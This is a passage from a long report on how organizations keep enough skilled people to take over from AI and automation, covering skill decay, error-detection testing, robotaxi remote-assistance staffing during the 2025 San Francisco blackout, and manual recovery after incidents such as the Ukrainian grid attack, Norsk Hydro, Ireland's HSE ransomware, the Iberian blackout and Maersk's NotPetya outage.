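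There is good evidence that simulators can teach specific skills. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical training. In 2011 Boet and colleagues reported in an anaesthesia journal that people retained complex procedural skills for at least a year after one session on a realistic simulator. This suggests that skills learned in a well-designed exercise can last longer than the 90-day rules imply, at least for a procedure that people know they will have to perform.

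Simulator training works less well if it repeats the same few events. Seven of the Boeing 747 pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others when the instruments failed. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers a small number of familiar failures and doesn't prepare pilots for others. Similarly, an operator who has rehearsed one AI fault ten times may have learned mainly to recognize that fault.

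If a site trained its AI on a simulator, as ENEOS Materials did, its operators could practise on the same simulator. They would need a way to switch off the AI there and run the current process themselves, including under any operating conditions that only the AI has used before. But if the simulator doesn't match the plant, the AI and its human backup could both have learned the same mistake. Some practice on the real equipment would help reveal this, along with problems that simulators usually leave out, such as stiff valves and expired passwords.

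A company could measure how well simulator practice carries over to live work by giving half its operators simulator sessions and the other half live manual shifts, then testing everyone on the real process a few months later. Equal results would justify replacing most of the live shifts with simulator sessions.

### Measuring whether people can still catch errors

Before people can take over from an AI that is still running, someone has to notice that it is wrong. Gan and Gan use the term *verification capacity* for the ability to detect a particular kind of error without the usual automated check. They argue that improving the automated check can weaken this capacity, because an organization with a very good check has less reason to keep its staff in practice.

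In their simulated example, a weak checker and the staff together catch 86.8% of errors. With a strong checker, they catch 99.3%, and the organization stops all routine practice. When the checker first fails, staff who worked with the weak one still catch 75.0% of errors, while those who worked with the strong one catch 21.5%. If the second group starts retraining at once, it reaches 71.5% after ten periods. These figures depend on the values chosen for the model. The organization in it pays for all the harm its errors cause, but still lets the skill go because over the long run the strong checker saves more than its rare failures cost.

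A company that cannot accept 21.5%, even briefly, therefore has to set a minimum for when the checker is down. In the example, ensuring that staff could always catch at least half of errors would add about 15% to the cost of using the strong checker.

To see whether staff meet such a minimum, a company can plant known errors among correct cases and have people review them without AI. It has to count false alarms too, since someone who flags everything will catch every error. The standard measure is

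*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of correct cases flagged),

where *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. Reviewers who catch 50 of 100 errors and wrongly flag 5 of 100 correct cases have a *d′* of 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. To catch 90 errors with the same number of false alarms, they would need a *d′* of 2.93.

A test of this size can distinguish those two levels, but it can't reliably detect a small decline from one test to the next. To detect one, companies would have to use more cases or combine many people's results. Planted errors also test only for problems that somebody has thought of, and a high score doesn't show that the reviewer could then run the plant.

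Accepting more false alarms can make up for some lost skill. In the simulation, letting reviewers flag 20% of correct cases instead of 5% raises the share of errors they catch at the start of the outage from 21.5% to 50.6%. But someone has to look into each extra alarm, so the company needs more people or has to slow the work down.

Gan and Gan also calculate how much skill a company needs in reserve until new training takes effect. The same arithmetic works for headcount. Suppose a take-back needs ten qualified people, a tenth of the staff resign or drop out from exhaustion each month, and replacements become useful in the fourth month of the take-back. The company must start with at least 14 qualified people, because 13 would fall below ten before the replacements were ready.

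### What to drill and how often

The pilot studies suggest that sites should spend most of their practice time on working out what the process is doing, deciding what comes next and checking whether the instruments are right. At Yokkaichi, an operator who has forgotten how to move a valve can probably relearn it quickly. Forgetting how far to move it, or what the column will do an hour later, is more serious. Drills should include wrong readings and unfamiliar faults. If the reversion mode leaves some automation on, crews should practise in that mode.

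No study supports a single practice interval for every task. Mengelkoch and colleagues found serious losses in procedural and mental skills after four months without practice, and both American rules use periods of about three months. Quarterly drills are therefore a reasonable starting point for diagnosis and planning skills. Well-learned manual tasks can probably go longer without practice, perhaps up to a year, but new employees who have never mastered them need training first.

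One twelve-hour session per quarter would take each person 48 hours a year, or 3% of the 1,600 productive hours assumed earlier. For a roster of 55 people, that is the working time of about 1.7 employees. This is little time compared with keeping three-quarters of the work manual, but nobody knows yet whether four sessions a year are enough to maintain manual skill in people who otherwise just watch an AI.

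A site can find out how often its operators need practice by testing them without AI at different times after their last practice. If nearly everyone passes after three months but a third fail after six, it should schedule practice at least every three months. Operators should take the first test without a warm-up, because a crew that passes only after a few hours of practice would not be ready for a real failure. The site should not count operators who fail toward its minimum staffing until they pass, even if they are on shift and hold the right licence.

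## How many people supervise automated fleets today

Most of the people who supervise driverless taxis answer questions from cars that are still driving themselves, so one person can serve many cars. The best-known figures come from *Advice, not control* (2026) by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one assistant for every 43 cars. The cars drove over four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for each hour that an assistant was on duty.

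The ratio is an average over all cities and hours. Some of the 3,000 cars are always charging or parked, and Waymo does not publish how many assistants are available to one city on a Saturday evening.

Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors later closed, needed more people. In November 2023 it told CNBC that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and that its cars were getting help 2–4% of the time. At those rates an assistant would have been busy for 30–80% of a shift, so Cruise seems to have staffed for its everyday workload. The New York Times reported 1.5 workers per car that month, but both figures could be right because the Times's figure covered Cruise's wider operations staff.

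### What the remote staff can do

In early 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about their remote staff. All seven refused to disclose how often these staff step in, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, but their replies explain what the staff can do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that its specialists can only give a truck information or advice, which the truck acts on only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck should pull off the freeway by itself.

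Waymo described a similar arrangement. Its assistants do anything from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. They reply to a car's request within seconds on average, and in most cases the car has resolved the problem itself before the reply arrives. About half the assistants work in the Philippines. A senior team in the United States handles collisions, police and towing. This team can also prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 nobody had used that tool outside training.

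Tesla gives its remote operators more control. As a last resort, they can drive a stationary car away at up to 10 mph, but only if the car's automated system grants them access. Tesla's software also checks the connection and the car's health before accepting commands. Remote driving could move a car whose automated system is working but can't handle a situation, though it might not help if the fault were in the system that grants access.

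| Staff | What they can do | Published number on duty |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo remote assistants | Answer questions and suggest a path | About 70 for 3,000 cars, including the senior team |
| Waymo's senior team | Also manage collisions and towing, and prompt a car forward at 2 mph | None |
| Tesla remote operators | Give advice, or drive a stopped car at up to 10 mph | None |
| Aurora specialists | Give advice to trucks | None |
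| Motional field staff | Go to a car that remote staff can't help | None |

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. This is a sensible protection against a remote assistant who misreads the traffic, but it has failed at least once. According to Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. The protection also limits what people can do when the AI is at fault, because an assistant who can only advise a car can't take control of it. Taking control usually requires a person to get into the driver's seat, and the companies' letters don't include the number of people on duty to do so.

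A company that runs short of remote staff cannot quickly train more. Motional's training, for example, takes about 60 days. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and, if necessary, calls in more people, passes work to another centre or puts fewer robotaxis on the road. Only taking cars off the road still works when every centre is busy, but the company has to do it before the cars get stuck.

### The San Francisco power cut

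On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the service, that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it can cross, then waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution during early deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, so they could handle them. But the power cut meant that hundreds of cars had reason to request confirmation at once, whereas a single broken light prompts only a few requests at different times.

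At about 5 pm, requests rose well above the usual level and replies slowed. Some cars stopped at dark intersections and waited there for replies, which added to the congestion. At 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and began parking cars or calling them back to depots faster. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo staff told a city hearing that the company had not cancelled trips in progress earlier because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. The electricity company's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic.

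Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to collect the car in at least 63 cases, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). The total includes some stops that dark signals didn't cause, such as stops in ordinary traffic.

The public figures don't show how long most of the cars stood still. Waymo at first treated the number of stops as confidential, and released it after a judge's ruling required companies to substantiate claims of confidentiality (CPUC, 2026). At the city hearing in March, it still declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

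*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a disabled Waymo car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and that a public transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, so ending new rides did not quickly clear the streets.

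The city and Waymo also disagree about when the trouble began. Waymo told the CPUC that its cars had no notable problems in the first hours. But the first firefighters to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 pm, found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it so other crews could get through. Waymo may not have considered one car out of 829 notable.

Emergency dispatchers also called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Six months earlier, dispatchers had called five times during another emergency without getting an effective response. According to SFMTA, Waymo dealt with that problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

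First responders, who aren't counted in any ratio of staff to cars, ended up doing some of the work of a roadside crew. The city documented at least four incidents in which they moved cars, while Waymo knew of two. The fire department received 58% more calls than on an average day, so Waymo was relying on people who had less time than usual to help.

Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who blamed an "operational management failure" rather than the cars' software. The fact that 96% of the stops ended without a retrieval supports his view. Still, Waymo had designed its cars to wait for an answer, so a shortage of assistants left them blocking intersections.

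The case also raises the question of what counts as a "minimal risk condition", the engineers' term for a safe state for a car. Smith argued in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the jams show why the industry's definition needs a minimum standard. If that standard required a stopped car to be out of the way of traffic, a company would need either cars that can always park themselves or enough crews to move the ones that can't.

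### How many people the fleet would have needed

The helpdesk arithmetic used earlier gives a rough estimate of the wait. Suppose all 829 cars had asked one question at once and each answer took 30 seconds. With 70 assistants free, the last car would have waited about six minutes. With only 20 free to help San Francisco, it would have waited about 21 minutes, and it might soon have reached another dark signal and asked again. The real requests were more spread out, and the figure of 70 dates from two months later, but even a modest surge could bring in requests faster than that many assistants could answer them.

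Collecting cars takes far more labour. If a crew needs an hour for each car, 20 crews could collect 63 cars in just over three hours. If a software fault had disabled all 829, the same crews would have needed about 41 hours.

Running the whole service by hand would take even more people. Waymo provided about 400,000 trips a week in early 2026. If a driver can complete two trips an hour and works 40 hours a week, the service would need 5,000 drivers. Waymo doesn't need to keep that many in reserve. Its passengers can usually take another taxi or a bus, so it can reasonably aim only for a safe state. Its staffing ratio is therefore a poor guide for a water company, whose customers can't easily switch to another supply.

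### What changed after the power cut

Waymo added an alert for sudden increases in questions from its cars about dark traffic signals, so its staff can react sooner. It can now also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of questions they send. At the March hearing, the company said it had increased training for its emergency hotline staff and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to say when it would have more capacity to respond, according to SFCTA. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to be able to bring in a much larger workforce in an emergency. The hearing also covered the possibility of paying workers from companies such as DoorDash to help stalled cars.

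Reducing the number of questions a fleet sends its human assistants is probably a better way to prepare for another power cut than hiring more assistants. A company would need an enormous number of assistants to answer a whole fleet at once, and most of them would have nothing to do on other days. But engineers can reduce only the questions whose causes they have anticipated.

The next big jam, on 4 July 2026, had a different cause. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco. The blockage lasted for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Remote assistants can't recharge a battery, so having more of them would not have moved those cars.

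Having cars request remote help less often can also create new risks. During the power cut, police directed traffic by hand at some of the dark intersections. A car that crosses without requesting help has to detect the officer and interpret the hand signals itself. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) reports that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 because of problems with manually controlled intersections and closed freeway lanes. The recall may be unrelated to the blackout update, but it concerns the kind of judgement a remote assistant might have supplied.

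Waymo's fleet had reached about 4,000 cars by October 2026, and the company reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). At one assistant for every 43 cars, 20,000 cars would need about 470 assistants on duty. Waymo probably won't hire that many. It told Markey that it forecasts requests for help by city and time of day to ensure it has enough staff, that its cars send fewer and fewer requests per mile, and that staffing levels "will change accordingly". This makes business sense, but if the cars improve mainly at handling ordinary days, each improvement leaves fewer people per car to help on bad days.

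San Francisco asked the CPUC to require each company to have an emergency plan that matches the size of its fleet, and to test the plan with city agencies in tabletop exercises and, if the city requests it, on the road. An on-road exercise with only the usual staff on duty would come close to an integrated drill. In August the CPUC approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

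### Ratios in other remote operations

Controllers in remote air-traffic towers, by contrast, do the work themselves. Since 2015, controllers in Sundsvall, Sweden, have used cameras to direct traffic at Örnsköldsvik airport, more than 100 kilometres away. European trials have also tested one controller handling up to three quiet airports at once. If several aircraft arrive together, the controller can make some wait. That ratio is lower than Waymo's, but it measures how much traffic a person can direct, whereas a robotaxi ratio measures how often the cars need help and gives little indication of how many a person could operate.

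In a 35-day trial at the Yokkaichi chemical plant, an AI controlled a column, replacing about 3,400 rounds of valve adjustments, and operators never had to take over. A company that set its staffing by the number of takeovers would have concluded that the column needed no operators. But an AI that needed a takeover every 12 days on average would still have about a 5% chance of going 35 days without one.

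## Incidents in which people ran plants, grids and hospitals by hand

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's remote staff had to cope for one evening with cars that mostly still drove themselves. Other organizations have lost their automation and had to do its work by hand, in some cases for months. Attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors in 2015. Ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, spread through the aluminium company Norsk Hydro in 2019 and Ireland's public health service in 2021. In April 2025, grid operators in Spain and Portugal had to restart their power system after a total blackout.

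None of these organizations seems to have published how many people did the manual work, so the incidents can't establish a minimum staffing level. They are more useful for comparing units that coped with units that didn't. If two hospital departments lose the same computers on the same morning and only one keeps treating patients, the kind of failure can't explain the difference. The record also overrepresents successes, because companies that close after an attack rarely commission reports on how their staff managed.

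### Switching a grid by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by E-ISAC, the US electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information, and SANS, a security training institute. The intruders opened circuit breakers from the operators' own workstations. Sobczak and Behr reported in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (2016) that workers could only watch as their substations were disabled. The intruders also erased computers and corrupted the devices that pass commands to the substations, so the control rooms could not have closed the breakers again even with new workstations.

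The companies sent technicians to operate the substations on site, and the power was back within hours. E-ISAC and SANS give no crew numbers, but a rough estimate is possible. One of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, reported that 30 of its substations were disconnected for three hours. If a crew needed an hour for each substation, including the drive, ten crews could have reconnected all 30 in three hours. The hour is a guess, but at that rate the same crews would need 30 hours for 300 substations, so a manual recovery that works for one region may not work for a whole country.

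The manual work continued after power was restored. Two months later, the US Department of Homeland Security reported that the companies were still running their networks with constraints. Until a company regains remote control, somebody has to drive out for each switching job that an operator used to do from a desk. The distributors therefore probably needed more field staff in January than they had in November, even though their customers had noticed nothing wrong for weeks.

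The crews could help only because the breakers still worked by hand. E-ISAC and SANS thought the three companies were attractive targets because they were so automated that an intruder could open breakers at many substations remotely. A company whose switchgear had no local controls would have the same weakness, and its crews could do nothing when they arrived.

### Norsk Hydro's missing order books

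Hackers attacked Norsk Hydro with ransomware in the early hours of 19 March 2019. Production lines stopped at some of its 170 plants, while others switched to manual operation (Briggs, 2019, *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*). Staff reportedly pulled old manuals out of filing cabinets and called in retired employees, but there seems to be no public record of how many retirees came or what they did.

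Output varied widely between the company's businesses. Nine days after the attack, Hydro reported that its smelters and rolling mills were producing normally with more manual work. Its main extrusion businesses, which press aluminium into shapes for carmakers and builders, were at 80–85% of normal output. Building Systems, which makes parts for windows, doors and façades, was at 40–50%. Claims Journal (2019) reported that by 5 April the extrusion businesses had reached about 90% and Building Systems about 75%, with workarounds that differed from plant to plant. The company estimated that the first week cost it 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner, or at least $35 million.

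Much of the gap probably arises because a smelter makes much the same metal every day, whereas a façade factory has to know what each customer ordered. Other accounts of the attack are consistent with this. Hydro's European plants went on casting billets, the solid logs of metal that go into extrusion presses, but a rival extruder told the commodity news service Argus that Hydro could not ship them without purchase order numbers and delivery addresses. Hydro's head of information security said in *Ransomware taught key lessons*, published by the Norwegian safety regulator Havtil, that plants could run by hand but found it hard to continue for long without customer lists or order books. The Japanese brewer Asahi had similar trouble in 2025, when a cyberattack took down its ordering system and staff had to take orders by hand.

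One Hydro plant used otherwise idle employees to get orders to its factory floor. Staff phoned customers and asked them to send orders by text or to personal email accounts, according to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*. The plant printed the orders on old computers from a storeroom, and salespeople put on safety gear and carried the sheets to the workers. The salespeople could not have run an extrusion press, so a count of qualified operators would have left them out, even though the presses had no work without them.

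Hydro's power stations needed no manual crews because the attack never reached them. Havtil explains that Norwegian emergency rules require hydropower plants to keep their systems separate from the rest of a company's IT. Regulators could similarly require that a fault in one plant's AI system cannot spread to another plant. Fewer people would then be needed to take back operations, even if no one worked faster.

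### Irish hospitals on paper

Ireland's Health Service Executive switched off all its computer systems on 14 May 2021, hours after ransomware began encrypting them. The service had more than 130,000 staff and covered 54 acute hospitals and about 4,000 sites. Staff lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked telephones, according to PwC's official review, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021). The doctors, nurses and clerks already on duty took over the work using pen and paper.

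Staff had to keep working by hand for much longer than anyone expected. After a month, the service had restored about half of its applications. Full recovery took 130 days, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), compared with an average of 70 days for such incidents. The attackers released a decryption key after six days, and PwC thought recovery would very likely have taken considerably longer without it.

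PwC found that services that still kept patient records on paper were arguably the best placed to carry on. Staff said the same in focus groups that Moore, Khurshid and colleagues (2023) held with 36 people a few months later for *A resilient workforce*. One participant called the effect on paper-based services "negligible", and some staff in residential homes found more time to sit and talk with residents. Acute and maternity hospitals, however, depended entirely on their computers. Their backup systems held basic patient data for only the last 7 to 15 days, which soon went out of date.

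Cancer care offers a closer comparison, because the patients had similar needs and often attended the same hospitals. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* (Flavin, O'Toole and colleagues, 2022) reports that all five public radiotherapy centres stopped treatment, interrupting the care of 513 patients. Chemotherapy continued with little disruption, since Ireland had not yet introduced electronic prescribing for it nationally, and urgent cancer surgery went ahead as planned. A radiotherapy machine has to load each patient's treatment plan from a database. Without that database, the departments did not know whom they had been treating, and even twice as many radiographers could have treated hardly anyone on the first morning. In Shelby's terms, radiotherapy was irreducible, while chemotherapy was degradable.

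The radiotherapy staff had to rebuild the missing information. They set up incident rooms, answered dedicated phone lines and asked patients how many sessions they had already had. They called family doctors and searched bins of confidential waste for notes. Private clinics, whose systems the attack had not affected, agreed to treat the most urgent patients, but each transferred patient needed a new scan and a new plan. The departments cancelled every outpatient appointment to free staff for this work.

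All five centres were treating patients again by 30 May but were still at half capacity in early June. The patients most at risk from a gap in treatment missed one to three working days in the Dublin network and six to 17 in Cork. Flavin and colleagues note that the centres used different software and had different IT arrangements, which may explain the difference better than staffing does. One lesson they draw is that radiotherapy departments should be able to store their own data and should have team members who understand the systems.

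Nobody knows how much care patients lost across the whole health service. Moore and colleagues found no evidence that treatment in the immediate aftermath had harmed anyone, but several participants feared that missed cases might come to light later. The workarounds did lead to mistakes. PwC heard of a surgeon who asked where a patient was, although the patient had already had the operation.

### Restarting the Iberian grid

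On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power at midday. The expert panel convened by the European grid operators' association, ENTSO-E (2026), blamed a combination of many factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected. The final collapse took about 90 seconds, according to heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. That is too fast for people in a control room to do much, but the recovery depended on them.

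Most power stations need electricity from the grid before they can start. A few, including many hydroelectric plants, can start without it, which is called a "black start". Operators use each of these plants to power a small island of the grid, add customers and generators while keeping supply and demand in balance, and then join the islands. Spain had eight islands running by 15:30, three hours after the collapse, according to the trade publication Power Peak Digest. Portugal restored its transmission network about 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain after about 15 and a half.

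Portugal's grid is much smaller, so its faster recovery is weak evidence about staffing. Some of the black-start units failed when operators called on them, and even a well-trained crew can't help restore power if its generator won't start. According to Digital Substation, the panel's final report recommends mandatory black-start tests every three years, or after significant changes to voltage regulators or protection systems. AI-run plants could also require tests after significant changes, since their systems are likely to change far more often than every three years.

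ENTSO-E's panel had 49 members, but the number of people who restarted the grid does not seem to be public. Even that number would be a weak guide to how many people an AI failure would require, because the fault was in the grid and the operators presumably still had their control software. If grid operators came to rely on AI for balancing and lost it during a blackout, they could need many more people than usual. Eight islands are in effect eight small grids, and someone would have to balance each by hand at the same time.

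The restart also took longer than a twelve-hour shift. Relief crews had to get to work in a country where trains and traffic lights had stopped, so planners preparing for this kind of event should not assume that the next shift will arrive on time.

### Jobs that appear when the computers stop

Irish hospitals needed runners to carry samples to the laboratory and results back to the wards, and somebody to update the whiteboards they used to track beds. A review of hospital attacks worldwide, *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, lists other equipment that stopped working, including pagers, electronic door locks and the pneumatic tubes that carry specimens. At Dax hospital in France, staff could no longer trace which instruments had been sterilized, and surgeons had to cancel operations.

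A planner who lists only the tasks that an AI performs would miss jobs like these. The planner can find them by looking at every connection between the AI and another system and asking who would carry the information if the connection failed. Suppose an AI that schedules a factory exchanges data with 12 other systems, and passing on each set of data by hand takes ten minutes an hour. During manual running, the factory would then need two people to move information, in addition to those making the scheduling decisions. Like Hydro's salespeople, these two wouldn't need an operator's skills, so a company might find them among staff whose own work had stopped.

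Coordinators are harder to find. Supervisors were among the busiest people in the Pickering drill, and Ireland had the same problem on a national scale. PwC reports that some key managers could not attend all the meetings and still do their recovery work. The internal communications team had about six people to keep 130,000 informed. Within a week the Irish Defence Forces were helping to organize the response, and staff told PwC that this let them concentrate on the recovery.

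Outside companies took up staff time at first, because health service staff had to explain to them how Irish hospitals worked, and sometimes both groups collected the same data without knowing it. The arrangement with private hospitals went more smoothly, partly because the health service had signed an agreement with them four months earlier to cover surges of COVID-19 patients and only had to adapt it. The private radiotherapy clinics also had their own computer systems. If they had shared the public system, they would probably have had to stop treatment too.

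### Staff who remembered the old way

Many younger Irish staff had never recorded anything on paper. Experienced colleagues taught them and often took the lead on the wards and in the clinics, according to Moore and colleagues. The health service's own review identified a risk that people who have only used a screen can easily overlook something on a paper chart because the layout is different.

Teaching takes the most useful people away from the work. If two of the six nurses on a ward know the paper system and each spends half of the first shift explaining it, the ward loses the equivalent of one nurse for that shift, when it is under the most strain. A short practice session once a year would move that teaching to a quieter time.

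Experienced staff also retire, as those at Hydro had. Calling them back might work for a few years after they leave, if the equipment hasn't changed and they are willing to come.

PwC treated the success of Ireland's paper-based services as a sign of how much the health service still had to modernize. It wanted computer systems that could survive an attack, and did not recommend that hospitals keep paper records. That seems right for normal days, when electronic records have obvious advantages. But a hospital can use computers every day and also keep printed forms, a recent printed patient list and staff who know how to work from paper. Some Irish sites had written recovery plans but no printed copies, so they could not open the plans when they needed them.

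### How an AI failure would differ

The staff in these incidents could still do the central part of their jobs. An Irish nurse gave medicines both before and during the attack, and a Hydro operator already knew the press. They mostly lost information, such as who the patient was, what the customer had ordered and where to send the metal. But if an AI had been making the decisions, the people taking over might have every record they needed and no recent practice in deciding what to do with them.

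The experience of Hydro and Ireland therefore applies best to AI that schedules work, handles orders or keeps records. It applies much less well to cases like the Yokkaichi column, where the AI makes the adjustments. Ukraine falls in between, because an AI could take over decisions about which breakers to open while line crews kept visiting the substations for maintenance. Those crews would keep some of the skills needed to take back operations.

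In other ways, an AI failure could be easier to handle. Ransomware disabled nearly every tool at once. According to Havtil, Hydro had to write the warning at its main entrance by hand because nobody could use a printer. A company that lost only its AI might still have email, telephones, databases and spreadsheets, so it could do the work with far fewer runners.

Ransomware is obvious, and everyone at Hydro knew within hours that something was wrong. But an AI could make bad decisions for a month before anyone noticed, and the people who took over would have to check a month of bad records while running the operation. None of the four incidents tested that combination, which could need more people than any of the incidents did.

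### Fatigue and relief

Hydro's *Cyber attack* describes the company's workarounds as work-intensive and says the company worked around the clock with everyone available. At the plant where salespeople carried the orders, the manager lived on site for the first week and napped on an office couch. This got the plant through the week, but with no one to relieve the manager in one of its most important posts.

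In Ireland, one clinician told Moore and colleagues about working 16 hours or more a day and still waking at four in the morning months later, worrying about the team's decisions. Another said that sick leave had "gone through the roof". The staff had just come through four waves of COVID-19, so the attack was not the only cause, but participants felt it had caused them more stress than the whole pandemic. The researchers spoke to only 36 people, most of them from badly affected services, so these accounts don't show how common such exhaustion was. Flavin and colleagues, who worked in the radiotherapy service, describe the first two weeks as the hardest and say that staff had no normal family life during that time.

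When people work hours like these, the headcount understates how many people the work requires. Someone who works five 16-hour days works 80 hours, or two ordinary weeks. If ten people keep a department running that way, its reversion mode needs 20. A planner who took the figure of ten from an incident report would hire half as many people as the job requires.

The shortage appears when the ten can no longer work the extra hours. If they return to normal hours in the third week, the department loses half its labour at once, perhaps months before the automation returns. Managers can prevent this by sending some people home to rest on the first day and arranging relief before anyone is exhausted, but that is hard to do when everyone expects the trouble to end soon. PwC found that Irish managers at first thought in terms of days or weeks and only later realized that the effects would last for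 months. To avoid guessing, an organization could treat every take-back as a long one until it has a repair date it trusts.

Staff still have extra work to do after the automation comes back. Some Irish services hired extra people to type paper notes into the restored systems. Radiotherapy staff who normally worked Monday to Friday treated patients at weekends to make up for missed sessions. Four to five months after the attack, one focus group participant estimated that productivity on the digital side of the work was still down 30%.

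A planner can estimate part of this backlog in advance. If a clinic sees 100 patients a day and each paper record takes six minutes to enter, every day on paper adds ten hours of typing. After 60 days, one person would need 15 weeks of full-time work to catch up, and the clinic would have to find that person while its regular staff were taking the leave they had postponed.

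## Incidents in which lost access delayed the people

Norsk Hydro's operators could still reach their presses, and Irish nurses could still reach their patients. In four other incidents, the failure also disabled the logins, doors, phones or repair tools that engineers needed, even though the companies had plenty of skilled engineers. None of the four began with an AI, but they are relevant to AI-run operations because a company may let its AI manage the same systems that staff would use to take over from it.

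### Facebook's locked data centres

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for almost six hours, according to ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week*. During routine maintenance, someone had issued a command to check the capacity of the backbone, the network that links the company's data centres. The command disconnected all of them (Facebook, 2021). An audit tool should have blocked it but had a bug. The servers that direct the rest of the internet to Facebook then became unreachable too, as they were designed to do if they lost contact with the data centres.

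Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres through the normal network or the separate emergency network. Many of the internal tools for finding the fault had also stopped working. Facebook sent people to the data centres, but its own security slowed them down, because the buildings are hard to enter and the routers are hard to alter even in person. Popular Science's *What we know about why Facebook went down* cites a New York Times report that digital badges were failing at some doors, which kept security engineers out of server rooms, and that staff couldn't make calls on company phones. Facebook's own account mentions the slow entry procedures but not the badges.

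Restarting was also risky, because a sudden return of traffic could have caused new crashes. Facebook credited its regular "storm" drills, in which it takes a data centre or a whole region offline, with helping the restart go smoothly. But no drill had simulated the loss of the backbone, so staff had apparently never practised getting in without it.

Facebook did not say how many engineers it sent. Sending more would probably have made little difference until the first ones could work on the routers.

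### Maersk's last login directory

The shipping company Maersk lost its entire login system. On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes and disabled the company's computers worldwide within about an hour, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *NotPetya Malware Attack on AP Moller-Maersk 2017* (2022). Cranes or gates had problems at 17 port terminals. Maersk had to replace 49,000 computers and 3,500 of its 6,200 servers.

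Maersk's most serious loss was Active Directory, the Microsoft system that stores a company's user accounts and checks its logins. Andrew Powell, who later became Maersk's security chief, said in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* that the malware destroyed both the main and backup copies. One copy survived in Lagos, where a power cut had taken the office offline. Maersk flew it to Copenhagen and rebuilt the network from it, but restoring the directory still took nine days. Powell thought companies should aim for 24 hours, because they can't repair anything else without it.

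Adam Banks, Maersk's security chief at the time, estimated that the Lagos copy saved as much as four weeks. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk's Former CISO*, he also said the company lost its office phones, which ran over the dead network, and the index of its backups, which was on an infected server. Banks had an assistant write phone numbers on a sheet of paper. Employees organized much of the recovery in WhatsApp groups on their own phones.

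Banks decided to shut down the network before calling the chief executive. Because he had clear authority, he didn't have to wait for permission, but the shutdown still took six to eight hours, and the malware had done most of its damage in seven minutes.

Accounts of how many people helped differ widely. Banks described an internal team of 2,000 and another 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM, while Deloitte describes a joint team of just over 130. Banks may have counted everyone who helped in any office, but neither figure is reliable enough for calculating staffing. Estimates of the cost also differ. Banks put it at $700 million, excluding lost revenue, whereas A.P. Moller - Maersk's *2017 Annual Report* estimated the effect on profits at $250–300 million.

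Some of the help needed little expertise. Maersk trained sales and support staff to set up computers from a clean copy of the software, which freed the technicians for harder work. But those staff could start only after someone had prepared the copy and found a way to distribute it. Maersk had planned to send it out on USB sticks, but no shop had enough.

### Machines that needed a key

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers. Microsoft put the number at 8.5 million (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%*). Some kept crashing when restarted. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) told customers to start these machines in a recovery mode, delete one file, switch them off and start them again.

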